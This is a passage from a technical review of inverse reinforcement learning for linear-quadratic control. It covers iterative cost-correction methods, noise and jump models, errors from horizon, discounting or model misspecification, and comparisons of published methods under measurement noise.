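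For the general system, the integrals of xx' and xu' must together have rank

n(n + 1)/2 + mn

If an adversary applies a disturbance d with z components, the learner also measures d, and the required rank rises by nz. Without an adversary, the two-state example needs rank 5, but data from an undisturbed expert can have rank at most 3.

For the third step, the learner uses data from its own system under any stabilising policy:

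∫x'Qᵢ₊₁x dτ = x(t)'Sᵢx(t) − x(t+T)'Sᵢx(t+T) + ∫(2u'RKᵢ₊₁x + x'Kᵢ₊₁'RKᵢ₊₁x) dτ

These integrals of xx' must have rank n(n + 1)/2. If the learner has already estimated K, it can skip this regression and use the shorter correction formula.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on a system with two states and one input. The expert's cost had Q = diag(8, 12) and R = 2, which is equivalent to diag(4, 6) with R = 1. The learner fixed R = 1, started from diag(1, 0.5) and reached

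Q = [2.28 2.67; 2.67 6.02]

with a gain error of 0.007. It needed 51 iterations, while an earlier method with two nested loops needed 3,370, of which 587 were in the outer loop. The learner also tracked the expert far better than a standard tracking controller did, with an error index of 0.016 against 1.45. But that controller used the uncorrected starting weights, so the comparison mainly shows that those weights were unsuitable.

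The reported 51 iterations seems inconsistent with the method's equations. If the learner solves them exactly from the same starting point, the gain error is still about 0.1 after 51 iterations. Reaching 0.01 takes nearly 600, close to the older method's 587 outer updates. The single loop avoids the 2,783 inner iterations, but the rest of the improvement must have another cause.

Small errors in the data-driven calculation could be that cause. If every s in the scalar example came out 0.001 too high, the gain would come within 0.01 of the target in about 80 iterations instead of 390, then pass the target and keep growing. If every s came out 0.001 too low, the gain would stop growing at 2.94. In the published run, the second entry of the gain is slightly above its target, which the exact iteration would not produce.

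The shorter correction formula is less sensitive to this kind of error. With the same constant error in s, the gain still converges to 3, and q ends at 2.996 or 3.004.

### Random noise and sudden jumps

*Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control* applies the loop to systems with random noise that grows with the state and the input:

dx = (Ax + Bu)dt + (Cx + Du)dW

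Here W is Brownian motion, and C and D set the size of the noise. Large inputs now add uncertainty, so the optimal gain becomes

K = (R + D'SD)⁻¹(B'S + D'SC)

The condition on the starting Q is the same, every intermediate policy stabilises the system in the mean-square sense, and the limit is again an equivalent cost.

In July 2026, *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* added sudden shocks, such as cyberattacks or credit defaults. In the simplest case, shocks arrive at an average rate λ, and each one changes the state by Ex + Fu. The model subtracts their average effect, so the mean state still follows A and B. With

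H_uu = R + D'SD + λF'SF

H_ux = B'S + D'SC + λF'SE

the learner's new gain is H_uu⁻¹H_ux, and the correction is

Qᵢ₊₁ = Qᵢ + (K − Kᵢ₊₁)'H_uu(K − Kᵢ₊₁)

The matrix S comes from a version of step 1 that includes the noise and jump terms. If 0 < Q₀ < Q̂ and R is fixed, the convergence theorem guarantees an equivalent cost. The proof shows that every intermediate gain stabilises the system. The learner needs the expert's gain but not the system matrices or the jump rate.

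The paper gives two ways to correct the learner's cost from data. The first, inverse Q-learning, uses the expert's trajectories. It fits one matrix H, which contains H_uu and H_ux, so that the quadratic form in x and u falls over each interval by the cost the expert incurs. This equation holds only if the expert applies exactly u = −Kx, but such data cannot reach the required rank. In the paper's example, the rank is at most 3, and the method needs 6. The paper adds a probing signal to the expert's input to raise the rank but omits the terms that this signal contributes to the equation, so the algorithm should not be implemented as printed.

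The second algorithm uses the learner's own trajectories. Its equations include the difference between the learner's input and −Kx, so they remain valid when a probing signal is added to the input. It requires an initial policy that stabilises the learner's system.

Both algorithms were run on a two-state system in which shocks arrive at a rate of 0.9 and each reduces the state by 35 per cent. The expert had Q = diag(1, 3), R = 5 and K = [2.228 0.774]. The learner fixed R = 5 and started from Q = diag(0.01, 0.01).

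| Algorithm | Learned Q | Reported gain | Optimal gain for the learned Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Q-learning | [5.98 −0.53; −0.53 0.07] | [2.218 0.784] | about [2.18 0.82] |
| Learner's own data | [4.38 −1.06; −1.06 0.44] | [2.228 0.781] | about [2.16 0.76] |

The reported gains are within about 0.015 of the expert's, but solving the forward problem for the learned costs gives the gains in the last column, which are off by 0.065 and 0.070. The learned costs are therefore less accurate than the reported gains suggest. For inverse Q-learning, the printed H is also inconsistent with its definition, since H_uu should be about 5.02 but is 56.8.

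Both learned costs also reverse the expert's priorities, giving the first state at least ten times the weight of the second, while the expert weights the second three times as heavily as the first.

(The initial policy in the second test does not quite stabilise the system, since the mean state grows at a rate of about 0.07. This hardly matters in an experiment that lasts one unit of time, and the equations do not depend on it. A longer run would need a different policy.)

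### Learning during or after the demonstration

If the learner knows the model, it can start the loop as soon as it has estimated K, and it needs no more observations to run the iterations.

The model-free variants differ in when they need data and from whom:

| Method | Data from the expert | Data from the learner | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, 2023 | States, inputs and disturbances, with a known probing signal | States, inputs and disturbances under a stabilising policy | During the demonstration or afterwards |
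| *Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control* | States and inputs | States and inputs | After one round of data collection |
| *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*, second algorithm | Only the gain K | States and inputs, with a probing signal | After the learner's own experiment |

In the 2023 simulation, the learner used ten new intervals of 0.008 seconds for each iteration, so its 51 iterations took 4.08 seconds. Someone had to inject the probing signal into the expert's controls throughout. The second jump algorithm is more practical for an outside observer, because the learner experiments only on its own system. But the learner must first obtain K from the expert, and its system must have the same dynamics as the expert's.

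Nguyen and Dao criticise iterative methods because repeated matrix inversions can amplify errors and some variants need an initial stabilising controller. A learner that already knows A, B and K can instead solve the linear matrix inequalities once. Iterating is more useful when the learner has to control its own system while it learns, since each intermediate policy is stabilising if the calculations are accurate.

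## Errors from a wrong horizon, imperfect behaviour or a wrong model

Every method so far assumes that the expert minimises an undiscounted cost over an infinite horizon, that it does so exactly, and that the learner has the right model or can estimate it. If one of these assumptions fails, the learner usually still gets an answer, and the answer may fit the data perfectly. The scalar example shows how wrong it can be, because there the whole inference comes down to one formula:

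q/r = k(k − 2a/b)

With k = 3 and a = b = 1, it gives the true value of 3.

### An unnoticed deadline

Suppose that the scalar expert has to stop at a fixed time and pays nothing for any error that remains. If τ is the time left, the Riccati equation becomes ds/dτ = 2s − s² + 3, with s = 0 at τ = 0. Its solution gives the gain

k(τ) = 3(1 − e^(−4τ)) / (1 + 3e^(−4τ))

The gain falls as the deadline approaches because the expert has less time to benefit from a correction. A learner that treats it as an infinite-horizon gain will underestimate q. If the expert instead faces a large terminal cost, such as 9x², it corrects more strongly near the end and the learner will overestimate q.

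| Time left (seconds) | Gain, no terminal cost | Inferred q/r | Gain, terminal cost 9x² | Inferred q/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.996 | 2.98 | 3.001 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.792 | 2.21 | 3.044 | 3.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.845 | −0.29 | 3.354 | 4.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.901 | −0.99 | 4.133 | 8.82 |

If the terminal cost is 3x², it equals the infinite-horizon value function, so the gain stays at 3 until the end and the deadline causes no error.

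With no terminal cost, the error in q/r is below 1 per cent as long as more than about 1.8 seconds remain. The state loses over 97 per cent of its initial value in that time. An infinite-horizon method is therefore safe if the expert has settled well before its deadline, but not for a short manoeuvre that ends while the expert is still correcting. Fitting the gain separately to the early and late parts of the record can show whether it changes.

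### What a changing gain reveals

A learner that knows about the deadline can use the changing gain to identify the dynamics. With an infinite horizon and unknown dynamics, the scalar expert's behaviour was consistent with a cost ratio of 3, 15 or a negative number, depending on b. With a deadline and no terminal cost, the state changes at −1.792 times its value when one second is left and −0.845 times its value when half a second is left. The gain falls by 0.947 between those times and the closed-loop rate rises by 0.947, so b = 1. Adding the gain to the rate then gives a = 1.

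In *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Meiling Yu and Yuan-Hua Ni extend this calculation to matrices. They subtract the time averages from the gain and from the closed-loop matrix A − BK(t), which leaves

ΔA_c(t) = −BΔK(t)

This determines B, and then A, if and only if the gain varies in every input direction. The learner must first know K(t) at each instant, but one trajectory gives only one state at a time, so the learner needs at least n demonstrations with linearly independent starting states, or at least 12 for the 12-state aircraft.

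A deadline does not by itself remove the ambiguity in Q. Yu and Ni show that when there are fewer inputs than states, changes in the running cost can still be offset by changes in the terminal cost. In the two-state example, an expert with Q = diag(2, 11) and no terminal cost behaves exactly like one with

Q = [3 −1.65; −1.65 8.2]

and a terminal cost of 0.05(x₁ − 4x₂)². A learner that knows there is no terminal cost can rule out the second explanation. Yu and Ni assume more generally that the terminal cost is a known multiple of Q, and give a numerical test of whether that makes the cost unique.

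They also remark that only the overall scale stays ambiguous when B is square and invertible. They overlook experts with separate tasks, whose relative weights stay ambiguous with or without a deadline. Their numerical test does detect this case.

Recovering R alone requires less information. Cao and colleagues' method uses the gain at selected times and can work when only the terminal cost is known. At the deadline the value function equals the terminal cost x'Fx, so RK = B'F. With a terminal cost of 9x², the scalar expert's final gain is 9, so r = 9/9 = 1. With no terminal cost, the final gain is zero for any r, so it can't be used to recover r.

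Yu and Ni tested their reconstruction method on a system with four states and two inputs, using 16 two-second demonstrations with noise 30 decibels below the signal. The median relative error in the cost was 0.059, compared with 0.334 for a method that first identified the system and then solved for the cost. Differences in numerical settings explain part of such gaps. On a 12-state system with more noise, the reconstruction method's advantage in cost error fell from 65 to 46 per cent when both methods used the same cost-fitting settings.

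Two further tests on the four-state system show how recovery fails:

- With a horizon of only 0.2 seconds, the mean cost error rose from 0.047 to 0.677. However, this test also had half as many demonstrations and starting states one-fifth as large, so it does not isolate the effect of the horizon.
- With the two-second horizon restored, 12 demonstrations and only the first ten samples used to fit the cost, the dynamics were still accurate but the cost error was 0.658. Those samples cover 0.09 seconds, during which the gain has little time to change.

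### Discounting

An expert may also care less about the future, so that it minimises

∫₀^∞ e^(−γt)(qx² + ru²) dt

where γ is the discount rate. Let z = e^(−γt/2)x and v = e^(−γt/2)u. The cost becomes the undiscounted integral of qz² + rv², and the product rule gives

dz/dt = (a − γ/2)z + bv

Discounting therefore has the same effect on the optimal gain as reducing the drift a by γ/2. The cost ratio becomes

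q/r = k(k − 2a/b + γ/b)

For k = 3, the ratio q/r is 3 without discounting and 6 with γ = 1. Both experts apply u = −3x, so no amount of data from this system can distinguish them. A learner that ignores discounting always underestimates q by γrk/b. If the true values are q = 1, r = 1 and γ = 1, the expert's gain is 1.62 and the learner infers q = −0.62.

With several states, introducing a discount rate γ leaves both S and K unchanged if Q is replaced by Q + γS. Requiring Q to be diagonal does not determine the discount rate either. In the two-state example, the gain [4.14 5.53] is optimal for diag(2, 11) without discounting and for about diag(5.8, 16.2) with γ = 1. The ratio of the two weights falls from 5.5 to 2.8, so the learner's choice of discount rate affects even the inferred relative importance of the states.

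Changing the dynamics can distinguish between the explanations. If the scalar drift rises from 1 to 2, the undiscounted expert with q = 3 raises its gain to 4.65, while the discounted expert with q = 6 raises its gain only to 4.37. Each observed gain gives one linear equation in q and γ, so two systems are enough to determine both if the expert keeps the same cost and discount rate.

### A wrong model of the system

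Using the wrong dynamics can cause a similar mistake. In the scalar example, a learner that overestimates the drift by 10 per cent infers q = 3(3 − 2.2) = 2.4, which is 20 per cent too low. The learner mistakes part of the effort that the expert makes because it penalises errors for effort needed to stop the state from growing.

The two-state example is more sensitive. Suppose the learner has the exact gain but uses a model in which the first entry of A is 2.2 instead of 2. The diagonal cost that explains the gain is then about diag(0.7, 11.8) instead of diag(2, 11). A 10 per cent error in one entry of A therefore reduces the first weight by nearly two-thirds. The optimality equations still hold exactly under the wrong model, so small residuals don't rule out a model error. Comparing the model's predicted motion with the observed motion would reveal it.

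The expert may have a wrong model too. If a scalar expert with q = 3 believes the drift is 0.5, it chooses a gain of 2.30. A learner that knows the true drift infers q = 0.70, because it attributes the expert's gain to a low state cost instead of a wrong belief about the drift.

### Imperfect behaviour

Now let the model and horizon be right, but let the expert miss the optimal input by e, so that u = −Kx + e. The identity that gave the price of departing from the optimal policy also gives the inverse Bellman error under the true cost:

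δ = x'Qx + u'Ru + 2x'S(Ax + Bu) = e'Re

The control residual is

Δ = 2B'Sx + 2Ru = 2Re

A mistake of 0.1 in the scalar example therefore produces an inverse Bellman error of 0.01 and a control residual of 0.2. The control residual keeps the sign of the mistake, so mistakes of opposite sign can cancel when the learner averages over many data points. They cannot cancel in the inverse Bellman error, which is never negative.

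Suppose that at x = 1 the expert is equally likely to apply an input 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. The control residuals cancel, but both inverse Bellman errors are 0.09. With r = 1, least squares on the stacked equations gives the correct s = 3 but q = 2.91. Input errors of ±e bias q by −e²/x², so errors of the same size at x = 0.3 reduce the inferred q to 2. This bias is a reason to prefer the two-step method when the expert is erratic. That method estimates the gain first, and regressing u on x gives k = 3 in both cases, and hence q = 3.

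Systematic mistakes do not average out in either method. An expert that always responds slightly too weakly, with e = 0.1x, has a gain of 2.9 and looks like a perfect optimiser with q = 2.61. A constant mistake e, perhaps from a badly centred control stick, is worse because the state settles at x = e/2 and the input at u = −e/2, so the late data give a gain of 1 and q = −1. Including a constant offset in the regression removes this error if the record also contains the initial transient.

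### Disturbances acting on the expert

Wind and other disturbances push the state off its optimal path, but they do not necessarily make the expert's choices wrong. Suppose a constant disturbance d acts on the scalar system, so that dx/dt = x + u + d, while the expert still applies u = −3x. The state comes to rest at d/2 instead of zero. The ratio of u to x is still −3, so a learner that knows a and b still finds q = 3.

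The error arises when the learner infers a from the observed motion. At rest, the expert's input appears to balance the drift exactly, so a learner that knows b = 1 but ignores the disturbance concludes that a = 3, and then that q = −9.

Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances*, address this case. They assume that the learner operates its own vehicle near the expert's and that both feel the same disturbance. The disturbance comes from a known linear system, dζ/dt = Fζ and d = Cζ, whose state ζ is unknown. For example, the learner might know the frequency of an oscillation but not its size or phase. Three estimators run in parallel:

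1. The learner compares its own vehicle's motion with its known dynamics f(x, u), and updates its estimate by dζ̂/dt = Fζ̂ + G(dx/dt − f(x, u) − Cζ̂), where G is a gain matrix.
2. It subtracts the estimated disturbance from the expert's motion over short intervals and uses concurrent learning to estimate the expert's dynamics.
3. It puts those dynamics, without the disturbance, into the inverse Bellman error and updates the cost from a history stack.

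In the simulation, a sinusoidal disturbance acts on two nonlinear vehicles, and the expert has three unknown dynamic parameters. The plotted errors in the disturbance, the dynamics and the cost all converge to zero. The chosen G violates the theorem's condition that F − GC be negative definite, but the disturbance estimate still converges because the eigenvalues of that matrix, about −0.25 ± 2.44i, have negative real parts. Its error takes about nine seconds to fall tenfold, so the learner has to purge early data. The simulation was not repeated without compensation, so it does not show how much the compensation improved the cost estimate.

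The assumption of identical disturbances is demanding. In the scalar example, suppose a constant wind pushes the expert 20 per cent harder than it pushes the learner. After subtracting its own estimate, the learner calculates a = 1.33 from the resting state and infers q = 1 instead of 3. The method also assumes the expert keeps its undisturbed policy. A pilot who notices a steady wind and holds the stick against it adds an offset to the input, which the learner would have to model separately.

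### Nonlinear experts

For a nonlinear system or a cost that is not quadratic, x'Sx and x'Qx are no longer adequate. The learner instead writes the value function and the state cost as weighted sums of chosen functions, called basis functions or features:

V(x) = w_V'σ_V(x) + ε_V(x)

Q(x) = w_Q'σ_Q(x) + ε_Q(x)

The terms ε_V and ε_Q are the approximation errors that remain with the best possible weights. The optimality equations are still linear in the weights, so the history stack and update law work as before. With suitable features, adding enough of them makes the errors and their gradients as small as desired on a bounded region, but this is not guaranteed outside that region.

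A small change to the scalar example shows the effect of missing features. Let the dynamics stay the same, but let the expert's cost be

3x² + 4x⁴ + x⁶ + u²

The value function is then 3x² + x⁴/2 and the optimal policy is u = −3x − x³. A learner that allows only quadratic costs and records the expert's input of −4 at x = 1 infers a state cost of 8x². This matches the true cost at x = 1 and leaves zero residuals, but it gives 2 instead of 1.02 at x = 0.5 and 32 instead of 140 at x = 2. Data from several states would leave non-zero residuals and so show that the true cost is not quadratic.

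Each added feature introduces another weight to estimate. A general quadratic in 12 states has 78 terms, and including all fourth-degree terms adds another 1,365. Features that are similar along the observed trajectory also reduce the smallest eigenvalue of the stacked data, which magnifies the effect of any remaining approximation error.

Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems*, extended Kamalapurkar's linear method in this way. The 2020 paper replaced the batch solution with a recursive update, and the 2022 paper removed the need to measure the full state. Its nonlinear experiment uses the same expert as the disturbance simulation, now without the disturbance:

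dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = θ₁x₁(π/2 + arctan 5x₁) + θ₂x₁²/(1 + 25x₁²) + θ₃x₂ + 3u

The true parameters, unknown to the learner, are θ = (−1, −2.5, 4). The cost is x₂² + u², which penalises speed and effort but not position. Despite the complicated dynamics, the optimal policy is simply u = −3x₂, and the value function is

V(x) = x₁²(π/2 + arctan 5x₁) + x₂²

Self and colleagues started all the cost and value-function weights at zero and used a stack of 150 points. Over 50 seconds, the state, dynamics and cost estimates converged to their true values. They chose the learning gains by trial and error.

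Two features of the design made this easier than a realistic problem. The expert's input included a known probing signal,

9 cos 3t + 6 cos 2t + 3 cos t + 15 cos 5t

which adds an average of about 176 per second to the cost. The learner also had exactly the right features, including the arctangent term in the value function. The experiment therefore tests whether the estimators converge together, but not what happens when the features are wrong.

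The choice of features also removes an ambiguity in the cost. The learner allowed only x₁² and x₂² in the state cost. If it had also allowed x₁x₂, it could have added cx₁² to the value function and subtracted 2cx₁x₂ from the cost without violating any optimality equation. Such costs are negative at some states, but least squares does not exclude them. The same ambiguity arises in the linear problem, where a diagonal Q removes it.

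More recently, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) has combined nonlinear dynamics, discounting and noisy observations.

### Human pilots

Pilot modelling is one of the main proposed uses of these methods. *Nonuniqueness and equivalence in online inverse reinforcement learning*, a thesis from Oklahoma State University, applies the regularised history stack observer to this problem. A linear-quadratic regulator replaced the pilot, as in the quadcopter flights of Town and colleagues, where its velocity commands sent the quadcopter to a chosen position and kept it hovering there.

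These flights test whether the observer works on real hardware, but not whether people behave optimally, because the simulated pilot was optimal by design. The evidence from real operators is older and less encouraging, since it includes Obermayer and Muckler's negative weights.

Reaction time alone could cause large errors. If the scalar expert responds to the state as it was 0.1 seconds earlier, its input is u(t) = −3x(t − 0.1). After a brief transient, the state decays as e^(−3.08t) and the observed ratio of u to x is −4.08. A learner that ignores the delay infers q = 8.5 instead of 3. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the state overshoots zero and oscillates as it settles, which no scalar cost of the assumed form can explain. A learner that uses human data should therefore estimate the delay or include it in the model before interpreting the weights as preferences.

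### Treating mistakes as noisy choices

Maximum-entropy methods build imperfect behaviour into the model of the expert. They assume that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and that costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones. For a Markov decision process with reward r and discount factor β, the expert's policy satisfies the soft Bellman equations

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s')]

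V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

and the expert picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In these equations, Q is the value of an action and not a cost matrix. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, over an infinite horizon, repeated application of these equations converges to a unique value function if the discount factor is below 1. Real demonstrations still end, but each can be treated as continuing forever in an extra absorbing state, for which the learner also needs a reward. In the linear-quadratic problem, zero is a natural choice, since an expert at rest on its target incurs no penalty.

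Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed discounted and long-run average versions of the method and showed that each leads to a convex optimisation problem. They tested algorithms for the discounted version on a simple queueing network inspired by air traffic management. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) uses the discounted version for large populations of interacting agents and notes that the problem can be read as maximum-likelihood estimation.

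The same idea has a simple form in the linear-quadratic problem. Suppose that the expert minimises its long-run average cost minus θ times the entropy of its input, which measures how spread out its choices are. The probability density of the input at state x is then proportional to

exp(−(u + Kx)'R(u + Kx)/θ)

This is a normal distribution with mean −Kx and covariance (θ/2)R⁻¹. With one input, the maximum-likelihood estimate of K is the ordinary least-squares estimate, as long as that estimate is optimal for some cost. For the scalar expert that errs by 0.3 in either direction, maximum likelihood gives k = 3 and q = 3, without the bias of the stacked equations.

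With several inputs, the scatter contains information that an exactly optimal expert would not provide. For the expert with two separate tasks, the relative importance λ had no effect on optimal behaviour. Under the noisy model, however, the variance of the second input is proportional to 1/λ, so the learner can estimate λ from the expert's mistakes. If the second task matters four times as much, the standard deviation of that input is half as large. The learner still can't distinguish between the costs on the line of equivalent costs in the two-state example, because they all have the same K and R and therefore predict the same distribution of inputs.

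The estimate of λ depends entirely on the assumption that the expert is more careful where mistakes matter more. A pilot may be less precise with one control because it is stiff or because the display is hard to read, and the learner would underestimate how much the task matters to the pilot. The model also treats mistakes as independent from one moment to the next, so it does not account for reaction delays or a steady bias.

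## Choosing a linear method and checking its answer

The table compares the methods' requirements and their proven guarantees for noise-free measurements. Every method that finds both Q and R finds them only up to a common scale.

| Method | Model knowledge | Measured signals | Finds | Data condition | Assumes a unique cost? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain regression with matrix inequalities | A and B | Full state, input | Q and R | States span the state space | No | An equivalent cost, or proof that none exists |
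| Batch least squares | Second-order form, plus full-rank data on the dynamics | Positions, input | Q and diagonal R | Σ̂ has full rank in every new stack | Yes | Converges to the true cost if the features are exact, otherwise to within a bound |
| Concurrent learning | Form of the dynamics; a separate estimator finds the parameters | Outputs, input | Q and R | Smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂'Σ̂ above a threshold, once or repeatedly | Yes | Bounded error if once; true cost if repeatedly and all other estimates become exact |
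| Memoryless observer | A, B and C | Outputs, input | Q and R | Persistent excitation | Yes | True cost |
| History stack observer | A, B and C | Outputs, input | Q and R | Well-conditioned full-rank stack, once or repeatedly | Yes | Bounded error if once; true cost if repeatedly |
| Regularised observer | A, B and C | Outputs, input | Q and R | States span the state space, their products span the symmetric matrices, and some weights fit the stack | No | Equivalent cost with exact states; within a chosen tolerance of one if informative data last long enough (R̂ must stay invertible) |
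| Iterative learner-expert methods | A and B, or probing data instead | Expert's gain or its states and inputs; often the learner's too | Q, for a chosen R | Small enough starting Q; without a model, rank at least n(n + 1)/2 + mn | No | Expert's gain and an equivalent Q |

### What decides the choice

A learner with a reliable model can use almost any of these methods. Without one, it needs data beyond the expert's plain feedback, such as records of earlier flights. If such data exist before the demonstration, it is usually simpler to estimate A and B, check the model's predictions and then use a method for known dynamics.

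Estimating the model and the cost together makes more sense if the dynamics may change during the demonstration, for example because an aircraft drops its load. As a safeguard for this case, Kamalapurkar's learner scores its velocity estimates against a smoothed derivative of the measured positions, and its model by simulating the last few seconds. It empties its history stack only when the combined score is better than it was for every stored point.

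If the sensors do not measure the full state, the learner needs an observer, but only if it has to answer during the run. Afterwards, it can use later measurements to estimate earlier states. In the two-state example, both modes grow without control, so errors shrink when the model runs backwards in time. An undisturbed expert finishes at rest, so the learner can set the final state to zero and reconstruct the trajectory from the recorded input. The scalar example shows how this works. With u = −3e⁻²ᵗ,

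x(t) = −∫ₜ^∞ e^(−(τ − t))u(τ) dτ = e⁻²ᵗ

which is the true trajectory from x₀ = 1. For systems that also have decaying modes, a Kalman smoother combines forward and backward estimates. Either way, the slow start that spoils an observer's first data points disappears.

The choice also depends on how long the data stay informative. If the expert settles once and stops, the method needs to store data. The memoryless observer suits only an expert whose signals keep varying throughout, although it has the small advantage of having no old stack to discard when the objective changes.

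Among the observers, the regularised version is the safer default because it also works when the cost is not unique. With a small ε, it is almost as fast as the original history stack observer with H = I. Concurrent learning may also give a usable answer when several costs fit. The 2022 method of Self and colleagues converged to different equivalent costs from different initial guesses in numerical experiments, though their theorem does not cover this case.

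Whether a guarantee is exact or bounded matters less than the table suggests, because the exact results require noise-free sensors and data that stay informative indefinitely, while a bounded error may be tiny or larger than the weights themselves. Self and colleagues note that a designer who knows the convergence rates of the other estimators can calculate a conservative estimate of how long the weights need to get near their bound. The available evidence on the size of the error with real sensors comes from simulations.

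### The history stack observers under noise

In 2020, Self and colleagues compared concurrent learning with two versions of the history stack observer on the two-state system. One version had a gain that rose over time and the other had Kalman gains. They added Gaussian noise to the measurements of x₁ and u and ran 50 trials of 100 seconds at each noise level. The table gives the average steady-state error, which is the sum of the relative errors in the five weights.

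| Noise standard deviation | Concurrent learning | History stack, rising gain | History stack, Kalman gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 5.52 | 1.47 | 1.41 |

At the highest noise level, the error of 1.41 still averages about 28 per cent per weight. Concurrent learning's error averages 110 per cent per weight. Setting all five weights to zero, without using the data, would give a smaller error than concurrent learning: exactly 5, or 100 per cent per weight.

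The noise was moderate compared with the signals. With the large probing signal, x₁ has a root-mean-square value of about 8.5, so a noise level of 1 is about 12 per cent of x₁. For an undisturbed expert starting from (1, 1), the same noise would be as large as the initial state. The results therefore provide little information about an expert without a probing signal.

The Kalman version's main advantage is faster convergence. Its error averaged over the whole run was 0.26 at a noise level of 0.1, compared with 0.85 for the rising gain, and 1.51 compared with 1.91 at a noise level of 1. In the steady state, the two versions' errors never differ by more than 0.07, and each version has the lower error at some noise levels. Self and colleagues do not report the spread between trials, so these small differences do not establish which is more accurate.

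The gap between the observers and concurrent learning is much larger, but its cause is unclear. Concurrent learning ran with a different, specially modified state estimator, and poor state estimates alone could have produced the gap. Running both update laws on the same state estimates would have separated the effect of the update law from that of the estimator. Self and colleagues were also testing their own methods, including the concurrent-learning baseline. They left the memoryless observer out of the noise tests and did not try gain regression. Their convergence proofs do not cover noise, so no theoretical result supports the ranking.

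### What the summed error hides

Individual weights may be off by much more or less than the average of 28 per cent. In the two-state example, the 1 per cent gain error that changed q₁₁ by about 30 per cent changes each of the other four weights by 5 per cent or less. A large summed error may therefore come mostly from q₁₁, while the gain is still nearly right.

Gain regression gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that the learner measures both states and the input with a noise level of 1, under the same probing signal, and subtracts that signal from the input. Noise in the recorded states makes least squares underestimate the gain, however long the record. It gives about [3.99 5.37] instead of [4.14 5.53], an error of around 3 per cent. The diagonal cost that explains this gain is

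Q = diag(0.23, 11.4)

instead of diag(2, 11). The summed error is 1.1, and q₁₁ accounts for about 0.9 of it. The learner would imitate the expert well but would wrongly conclude that the expert hardly cares about x₁.

If the noise variance σ² is known, the learner can remove this bias by replacing XX' in the regression with XX' − Nσ²I, where N is the number of samples. The 2020 simulations used steps of 0.005 seconds, so a run has 20,000 samples. With that many, the remaining random error would typically be about 0.2 per cent in the gain and 5 per cent in q₁₁. These estimates assume independent noise in each sample and a sensor for both states, so they are not directly comparable with the results from the observers, which measured only x₁. They still show how much a learner can reduce error by averaging over a whole record instead of using a stack of five points.

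### The regularised observer with and without Kalman gains

Town and colleagues also ran 50 trials at each of three noise levels on their three-state system, whose cost is not unique. Comparing weights would be meaningless there, so they solved the forward problem for each learned cost and calculated the root-mean-square difference between the resulting trajectory and the expert's. They also measured the error in the gain over the last 30 seconds.

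Town and colleagues compared the hand-tuned regularised observer with a version that used one Kalman gain for the state and another for the weights, at sensor noise standard deviations of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. They conclude that the Kalman gains can reduce the error, but they call the investigation purely heuristic because their analysis does not consider noise.

The design limits what else the trials can show. For the highest noise level, Town and colleagues doubled the amplitude of the probing signal from 0.5 to 1, so the errors at that level are not directly comparable with the others. Because they also added noise with a standard deviation of about 7 to the weight estimates, the sensors were not the only source of error. They compared the Kalman version with only one hand-tuned observer, whose poles they had chosen by trial and error for fast convergence. A slower observer might have filtered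 out more of the noise.

The behavioural measures are better for most purposes, even when the cost function is unique. They directly test whether the learner can act like the expert, and a poorly determined weight cannot dominate them.

### When estimating the gain first is enough

For a linear expert with a fixed objective and known dynamics, the simplest method is to record the demonstration, estimate K by regression and solve the matrix inequalities once. This method uses all the data, needs no learning rates and does not assume a unique cost function. If the learner needs the answer only after the demonstration, there is little reason to use anything more complicated.

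With exact data, this offline method solves the two-state example using two data points, a 2 × 2 matrix inverse and a small convex problem. Self and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that offline methods typically need a large amount of training data and iterative, computationally intensive training, which is a fair description of many machine learning methods but not of this one. Nguyen and Dao show with their convex method for discrete-time systems that working offline does not always require a model.

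A more serious objection, which Zhang and colleagues raise in the finite-horizon setting, is that identifying the gains separately ignores the fact that a linear-quadratic regulator generated them. This can waste a lot of information over an infinite horizon too. If the aircraft with 12 states and 4 inputs has diagonal Q and R, its cost has 15 free weights once the scale is fixed, but unrestricted regression estimates 48 gain entries. With noisy data, the learner can start from the two-step answer and adjust the 15 weights until the optimal policy best fits the recorded inputs. This adjustment is not a convex problem, so a good starting point is important.

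Noise can also produce an estimated gain that is not exactly optimal for any cost. For finite horizons, *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a matrix inequality to test whether any cost fits an observed gain and, if none does, finds the cost with the smallest control residual. The theory of noisy data is also incomplete for offline methods. For example, Cao and colleagues leave partial and noisy data to future work.

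The strongest reason for learning online is that the expert's objective may change. Suppose the scalar expert makes a one-unit move with q = 3 and then another with q = 8, for which its gain is 4. A regression over both moves gives k = 3.4 and hence q = 4.76, which matches neither true value. A learner that checks each new measurement would detect the change at the start of the second move, when the expert applies an input of −4 instead of the −3 expected under the old cost.

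The learner can track such a change without a special online update law by repeating the gain regression over a sliding window of recent data and solving for the cost again whenever the gain changes. For the aircraft, each regression inverts a 12 × 12 matrix, and the convex problem that follows has 165 unknowns, which is small for standard solvers.

The online observers estimate unmeasured states during the run, change the weights smoothly and need only a modest, predictable amount of computation at each step. Their proofs also account for how early errors in the state estimate affect the cost. These are good reasons to use them on board a vehicle, but neither set of noise trials tested whether they are more accurate than repeated gain regression on the same data.

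### Checking the inferred cost

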